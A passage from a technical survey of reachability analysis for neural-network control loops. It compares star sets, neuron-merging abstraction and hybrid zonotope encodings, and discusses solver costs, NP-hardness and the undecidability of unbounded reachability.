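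Tran and colleagues also estimated the probability by simulating ten million random inputs. They report an estimate of 0.0000004, which corresponds to four violations, but the exact result predicts about 90. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. The two calculations may have used different input distributions, or one of them may contain an error.

In a control loop, the discarded probability accumulates over the steps. If each step discards stars with a total probability of 0.005, the upper bound after 50 steps is at least 0.25. The folding loop is worse because the filter can discard every star at once. If the initial state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each of the 65,536 stars after 16 steps has a probability of about 0.000015, which is still above the threshold. At step 17 every star falls below the threshold and is discarded, so the analysis can only show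 that the violation probability is between 0 and 1.

Filtering therefore works best when a few stars hold nearly all the probability, as may have been the case in StarV's cruise control runs. Even a very small upper bound does not prove safety, because the discarded stars may contain unsafe states.

### Replacing the controller with a smaller one

In *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Lal and Prabhakar reduce the number of neurons before the analysis begins. They divide each hidden layer into groups and replace each group with a single neuron. The weight between two groups becomes an interval, from the lowest to the highest weight between their members. Each new neuron also has a count of the neurons it replaces, so that its output has the right total effect on the next layer.

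The smaller network's weights are intervals, so one input can produce many outputs. Together, these outputs over-approximate the original controller's behaviour. To compute them, the method builds one ordinary network from the lower ends of the intervals and another from the upper ends. For inputs of fixed sign, every possible output lies between the outputs of these two networks. The method passes stars through both networks, takes the convex hull of the results and sends it to the plant.

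Lal and Prabhakar tested this on a linear model of a cart with a rotating weight. The plant has four state variables, and the controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the average time per control step and the range of the fourth state variable.

| Steps | 100 neurons per layer | 13 neurons per layer | 7 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.73 s, 2.64 to 2.84 | 0.23 s, 5.0 to 6.8 × 10⁶ | 0.11 s, 6.0 to 3.1 × 10⁷ |
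| 4 | 19.67 s, 3.25 to 3.38 | 2.21 s, 0 to 1.1 × 10¹³ | 0.47 s, 0 to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 16.86 s, 2.80 to 2.94 | 3.42 s, 0 to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.96 s, 0 to 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| 8 | 14.29 s, range misprinted | 4.20 s, 0 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.46 s, 0 to 7.8 × 10²⁰ |

The smaller networks took much less time, but their ranges are useless for a safety proof. The results for two steps also contain an error. An over-approximation has to include the original range of 2.64 to 2.84, but the ranges for both smaller networks start at 5 or above.

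Interval weights probably cause most of the growth. In each layer, an uncertain output is multiplied by an uncertain weight, and the products add up over the merged neurons. The loop then feeds the wider range back into the same network. Lal and Prabhakar also combine the state and control sets as if they were independent, which adds the error seen in the tank example.

Merging fewer neurons together gives a more precise result but saves less computation. On four ACAS Xu networks, merging neurons in groups of eight or four was too coarse to prove that one output stays below 10¹². Merging them in pairs was precise enough, and took 3.7 to 5.6 s per network. Even this limit is very loose, since the usual one for this property is 1,500. Lal and Prabhakar propose using counterexamples to decide which groups to divide, which would apply the approximate-first strategy to the controller's structure.

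## Exact sets stored without listing the pieces

Merging and relaxation keep the list of stars short by admitting unreachable states. A hybrid zonotope replaces the list with a single description and stays exact. It is the set of all points

c + Gξ + Hs, with Pξ + Qs = r,

where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of s is either −1 or 1. The columns of G are the continuous generators and those of H the binary generators. Each variable has one generator, so counting generators is the same as counting variables. Once s is fixed, what remains is a single bounded polytope, which a star could also describe. Changing one entry of s selects a different polytope.

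### One ReLU

The tank's controller has a neuron whose input z ranges from −4 to 4 and whose output is y = max(0, z). The encoding that Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, give for a single ReLU becomes, for this range,

z = 2 − 2ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ − 2s, y = 2 − 2ξ₂,

with the constraints ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1.

If s = 1, the second constraint becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2. Neither variable can exceed 1, so both equal 1 and y = 0. The first constraint leaves ξ₁ free, so z = −2 − 2ξ₁ runs from −4 to 0, which gives the "off" branch. If s = −1, the first constraint forces ξ₁ to 1 and the second leaves ξ₂ free. Then z and y both equal 2 − 2ξ₂ and run from 0 to 4, which gives the "on" branch. The bent line takes four continuous generators, one binary generator and two constraints.

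Ortiz and colleagues get the same numbers geometrically. They intersect a fixed parallelogram with a second one of the same shape, which the binary variable moves between two positions. In one position the two touch only along the ReLU's "off" branch, and in the other only along its "on" branch, so the two intersections together form the ReLU's graph.

### From one neuron to the whole loop

To encode a network, Ortiz and colleagues place one such set per neuron side by side, then connect the layers by requiring each neuron's input to equal the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. This adds one constraint per neuron. The resulting set contains every network input up to a bound chosen in advance, paired with the output it produces. The analysis can therefore build the set once and reuse it for any initial set within that bound, whereas a star analysis has to start again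 whenever the initial set changes.

For the control loop, the analysis selects the pairs (x, u) whose state x lies in X(k), then applies the matrix [A B] to obtain Ax + Bu. This selection adds one constraint per state variable. Each u stays paired with its own x, which avoids the error caused by using independent sets in the tank analysis. The variables of X(k) remain in the description of X(k+1), which preserves the link to the initial states.

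With N neurons and n state variables, the sizes that Ortiz and colleagues prove are:

| | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Network | 4N | N | 3N |
| Added by each control step | 4N | N | n + 3N |
| 100 neurons, 6 states, 50 steps | 20,000 | 5,000 | 15,300 |

The last row leaves out the few generators of the initial set. It may also be slightly too low, because Ortiz and colleagues count n further generators for the network's input in their examples but omit them from their theorem. Adding these at every step would give 20,300 continuous generators instead of 20,000.

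The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of steps. Storing every entry of the constraint matrices would take about 380 million numbers, or 3 GB, for the last row, and this grows with the square of the number of steps. But most entries are zero because each constraint involves only a few neighbouring layers, so a program can store just the nonzero entries.

### Storage and queries

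A compact description is useful only if the analysis can use it to answer questions about the set. To test whether X(k) meets an unsafe region, the analysis adds the region's inequalities to the constraints and looks for values of ξ and s that satisfy them all. Because each entry of s can take only two values, this is a mixed-integer linear program. With 5,000 binary variables, s has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and each would need its own linear program.

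Solvers avoid trying them all by branch and bound:

1. Let every entry of s take any value between −1 and 1, and solve the resulting linear program.
2. If it has no solution, no piece meets the unsafe region and the set is safe.
3. If it has a solution in which every entry of s is −1 or 1, that solution describes a real trajectory into the unsafe region.
4. Otherwise, pick an entry with a value in between, fix it at −1 in one case and at 1 in another, and repeat the procedure for both.

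A case with ten entries fixed covers every piece that agrees on those ten neurons. With 50 binary variables, if the linear program for that case has no solution, the solver rules out 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, at once. This is the main reply to the objection that hybrid zonotopes only move the exponential growth from storage to queries. A star analysis must process every piece before it can report "safe", whereas a solver may never process most of them individually.

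When s can take any value between −1 and 1, the single-ReLU set becomes the triangle that approximate stars use. The first linear program therefore gives the same verdict as an approximate star carried through the whole loop, provided both methods use the same input ranges. Each branching step then makes one relaxed neuron exact again.

The same question can also go to a solver without any hybrid zonotope. For a neuron with input between l and u, the usual "big-M" encoding uses a variable δ that is 0 or 1 and the constraints

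y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ to 0 forces y to 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z. This encoding also takes one binary variable per neuron and relaxes to the triangle, so hybrid zonotopes give the solver no tighter starting point. But they do provide a set that the analysis can map, intersect and reuse.

In both encodings, the solver's progress depends on the input ranges. Zhang and colleagues used −400 to 400 for every neuron in one example. If a neuron's input actually stays between −1 and 1, the triangle for that range allows an output of at most 0.5 when the input is 0, but the triangle for the wide range allows up to 200. Wide ranges keep the set exact, but the first linear programs rule out very little unless the solver tightens the ranges itself.

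### Two loops with 2ᵏ stars

The folding loop produces 2ᵏ stars in k steps, but a hybrid zonotope can store the exact set compactly. After 50 steps, it has 200 continuous generators, 50 binary generators and 200 constraints, in place of about 10¹⁵ stars. Suppose states of 1.01 or more are unsafe. The relaxed set has the same range as the exact set, from 0 to 1, so the first linear program has no solution, which proves safety.

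Finding a violation is also quick in this loop. If states of 0.999 or more are unsafe at step 50, the solver can fix the neurons one by one as on or off and never has to undo a choice, because every on/off sequence leads to a piece that covers the whole interval. Exponential growth becomes a problem again only when the task is to list all the unsafe starting states. They form 2⁴⁹ separate intervals, which the hybrid zonotope describes compactly but no program can print in a reasonable time.

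Other loops with 2ᵏ stars are harder. Suppose a cart moves along a line in 49 pushes, each between −1 and 1 m. The initial state contains all the pushes, along with the cart's position q and the total distance travelled p, which both start at zero. At every control step the plant applies the next push r and moves the others forward in the queue. The controller has one neuron, u = max(0, r), and the plant computes

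q′ = q + r, p′ = p − r + 2u.

Since 2u − r = |r|, the variable p adds up the distances. Each step splits every star in two according to the direction of the push, so after 49 steps there are 2⁴⁹ stars, or about 560 trillion.

Suppose the unsafe states are those in which the cart has travelled 49 m and is within half a metre of its starting point. These states are unreachable because travelling 49 m takes 49 full-length pushes, and an odd number of one-metre moves cannot cancel out. But a relaxed neuron lets a push of zero count as a full metre of travel, so the first linear program finds a false violation.

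Fixing a push's direction forces it to be a full metre long, but the relaxed pushes can still cancel the fixed ones until 25 are fixed in the same direction. No case closes before the solver has fixed 25 directions, so plain branch and bound must examine at least 2²⁵ cases, or about 34 million. This is a tiny fraction of the number of stars, but it doubles with every two additional pushes.

Commercial solvers combine branching with other techniques, such as extra constraints that exploit the binary variables, and might answer this question quickly. But they could not answer such questions quickly for every loop unless a widely believed conjecture about computational hardness is false.

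### The earlier construction

Zhang and Xu had already computed exact reachable sets of ReLU loops as hybrid zonotopes in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), but with a much larger encoding. Their algorithm splits the set as stepReLU does, then combines the two halves into one hybrid zonotope. Each half keeps a full copy of the earlier variables, and the combination needs one more binary variable to choose between them, so a set with b binary variables becomes one with 2b + 1. The count grows from 1 to 3 to 7, reaching 2ᴺ − 1 after N unstable neurons. For 12 neurons, that is 4,095 binary variables, compared with 12 in the newer encoding.

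Ortiz and colleagues criticise this exponential growth and present the linear growth of their own method as the main difference. Zhang and Xu acknowledge the exponential growth in the conference version of their paper, giving a worst case of 2ᴺ − 1 binary variables and about 4ᴺ continuous ones. The later letter on backward reachability also describes its linear encoding as an improvement on the exponential one. Zhang and colleagues submitted that letter in March 2023, shortly before the preprint by Ortiz and colleagues appeared, so the two groups seem to have found the linear encoding independently. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues needed six continuous generators and five constraints per neuron. They removed redundant ones for the published letter, leaving four generators and three constraints.

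Their similar remark about star sets also mentions binary variables. Stars have none, so it can only refer to the number of stars.

The larger encoding can have a tighter relaxation. For the two-neuron layer on the square, it relaxes to the exact output triangle, while relaxing each neuron separately gives the larger pentagon. Zhang and Xu claim a stronger theorem, that relaxing all the binary variables always gives the convex hull of the reachable set.

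A small example contradicts the theorem. If two neurons receive the same input between −1 and 1, their outputs are always equal, so the convex hull contains only equal pairs. But at an input of 0, the relaxed set includes points where the first neuron outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. The pair (0.5, 0) is outside the convex hull. The relaxed set is still a valid over-approximation, but not always the tightest convex one.

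### Sizes and times in the experiments

The experiments cover small loops. Several use the double integrator, a standard model of an object moving along a line. Its state is the object's position and velocity, and its input is the object's acceleration.

| Study and loop | Steps | Binary variables | Time to compute the sets (s) | Time to answer the safety question (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz and colleagues, double integrator | 5 | 60 | not stated | not stated |
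| Zhang and Xu, double integrator | 2 | not stated | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| Zhang and Xu, vehicle model with 4 states | 1 | not stated | 0.062 | not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, double integrator | 5 | 85 | 0.045 | 0.639 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ground robot | 5 | 95 | 0.012 | 0.745 |
| Zhang and colleagues, pendulum | 50 | 600 | 0.891 | not stated |

Ortiz and colleagues trained a controller with 12 neurons to imitate a model predictive controller. They started the loop from a square of positions between 2.5 and 3 and velocities between −0.25 and 0.25 to check whether it reaches a small goal square around the origin. After five steps, the set had 60 binary variables but only eight feasible combinations of their values. An exact star analysis would have needed about eight stars, so this loop doesn't test the advantage of compact storage.

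Ortiz and colleagues found a similar gap for a network on its own. They trained a network of 40 neurons to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂), and only 829 of about 10¹² combinations were feasible. Feasible combinations correspond to activation patterns, so this is further evidence that trained networks produce far fewer pieces than the worst case.

Zhang and Xu come closest to a direct comparison with stars. Their baseline is their own earlier method, which lists the pieces of the exact set as constrained zonotopes, much as NNV lists stars. It took 0.312 s for two steps on the double integrator and 0.110 s for one step on the vehicle model, about twice as long as the hybrid zonotope method in both cases.

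They also timed the safety check on the double integrator. It took 0.063 s with the list and 0.016 s with the hybrid zonotope, because the list needs several linear programs per step and the hybrid zonotope needs one mixed-integer program. However, the two checks used different solvers, and the timings cover at most two steps, too few to show which method scales better. The larger encoding they used could itself grow exponentially. None of these studies timed a star-based tool on the same loop.

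The letter by Zhang and colleagues treats the memory needed to store a set separately from the computation needed to query it. Its method works backwards, computing the states from which the loop enters a target region after a given number of steps. If none of these states lies in the initial set, the loop is safe. In the double integrator example, the controller has 15 hidden neurons, and two more ReLUs limit its output to between −1 and 1. The set for five steps has 352 continuous generators, 85 binary generators and 265 constraints.

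Checking safety took 14 times as long as computing the sets for the double integrator and 64 times as long for the ground robot, but less than a second in both cases. On the double integrator, two methods based on linear programming took 1.23 and 11.7 s to compute over-approximate sets, and both raised a false alarm where the exact sets proved the loop safe.

In the example with the longest horizon, which appears only in the preprint, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 12 neurons to predict the motion of a damped pendulum, then computed 50 backward reachable sets in 0.891 s. Vincent and Schwager's RPM, which finds the polytopes one by one, took 69.8 s for the same sets. The comparison is uneven in favour of hybrid zonotopes, because RPM's time includes finding the polytopes, while the 0.891 s covers only writing down the description. With hybrid zonotopes, finding the polytopes is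 deferred to later queries. The fifth set, for example, has 60 binary variables, but only 31 combinations of their values are feasible, and finding those 31 takes additional work.

In the 2023 studies of the linear encoding, the largest set with a timed query has 95 binary variables. The 100-neuron example above has more than 50 times as many. Zhang and Xu point out that commercial solvers often do well on mixed-integer programs despite their worst-case difficulty, but solve times for five-step problems are weak evidence of how long a program of that size would take.

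### Limiting the number of binary variables

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) presents the most recent of these methods, for loops in which both the plant and the controller are recurrent ReLU networks. The method first bounds each neuron's input with CROWN, a fast technique that passes linear bounds through a network. Neurons that these bounds show to be always on or always off need no binary variable.

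If too many unstable neurons remain, the method ranks them across all layers by the area of their relaxation triangles and relaxes enough of them to keep the number treated exactly within a fixed limit. The result is exact if the limit is high enough and a single convex set if the limit is zero.

This resembles an exact star analysis with a cap on its size, but the cap is on neurons instead of pieces, so a limit of 50 binary variables allows up to 2⁵⁰ pieces.

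The method stores pairs of initial and later states. Restricting the initial state gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later state to a target gives the backward reachable set, so both come from one computation. The pairs also record which initial states lead to each later state, which is lost when sets are merged.

### Hardness over a fixed number of steps

No encoding can make every query fast, because reachability is hard to decide even for a single pass through a network. Deciding whether any input in one polytope leads to an output in another is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* credits the result to Katz and colleagues and notes that Sälzer and Lange later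 repaired parts of the proof.

The result also holds for a control loop with a linear plant and a fixed number of steps. Reachability for the loop is at least as hard as for a single pass, because the plant may copy the controller's output into the next state. The problem stays in the same complexity class because, given the on/off state of every neuron at every step, one linear program can check whether the loop can reach the target with those states. This assumes that the number of steps is not exponentially larger than the description of the loop.

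If every loop had only polynomially many stars, the exact star algorithm would answer an NP-complete question in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no algorithm can do this, and if they are right, some loops must have more than polynomially many stars. The folding loop is already an example of such a loop, and its star count doesn't depend on that unproved assumption.

Hardness does not imply that a particular loop has many stars, and a loop with many stars can still be easy to analyse, as the folding loop is with its 2ᵏ stars and easy safety questions. Safety questions are always easy when a loop has few stars, because each star needs only a polynomial number of linear programs. The hyperplane arrangement bound is polynomial in the number of neurons when the numbers of state variables, layers and control steps are fixed, so at least one of these three numbers must grow in the hard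 cases. The cart, for example, needs a new state variable for every push.

### Undecidability over unlimited time

Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, if the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can decide for every ReLU loop whether it reaches a given target. Their proof uses a plant that only copies the controller's output into the next state, and a controller with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

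In the proof, the loop simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose program is a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops. The loop's state holds the current line number and the two counters, and each control step carries out one instruction.

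The network needs to know which instruction to carry out. For a line number p and an instruction on line j, let t = max(0, p − j + 1). Then

max(0, t − 2 max(0, t − 1))

equals 1 if p = j and 0 for every other whole number p. The network computes this signal for every line, and each signal switches on the part of the network that carries out its instruction. Subtraction is a natural task for a ReLU, because a counter at zero has to stay there, and max(0, c − 1) does exactly that. The program stops if and only if the loop reaches a state whose line number is that of the final "stop" instruction, so an algorithm for the loop would also decide whether programs stop.

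The question remains undecidable even if the controller has one wide hidden layer instead of six. Such a controller can compute one layer of the deeper network at each control step and store the intermediate results in extra state variables. Each instruction then takes seven control steps.

The machine starts from a single state, so the exact analysis has only one star and a hybrid zonotope needs no binary variables. Compact storage therefore can't remove the undecidability, which arises because the next step might reach the target no matter how many have already been computed. Limiting the size of the numbers doesn't help in general either, since Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability result by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose neurons cannot output more than 1.

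When the plant is linear, reachability within any fixed number of steps is still decidable, because the exact star algorithm always finishes, although it may take exponential time. Repeatedly increasing the number of steps will eventually find any target the loop can reach, but the search may run forever if the target is unreachable.

Undecidability does not rule out proofs for particular loops either. The folding loop maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, so no state above 1 is ever reachable. Checking this takes one control step and two stars.
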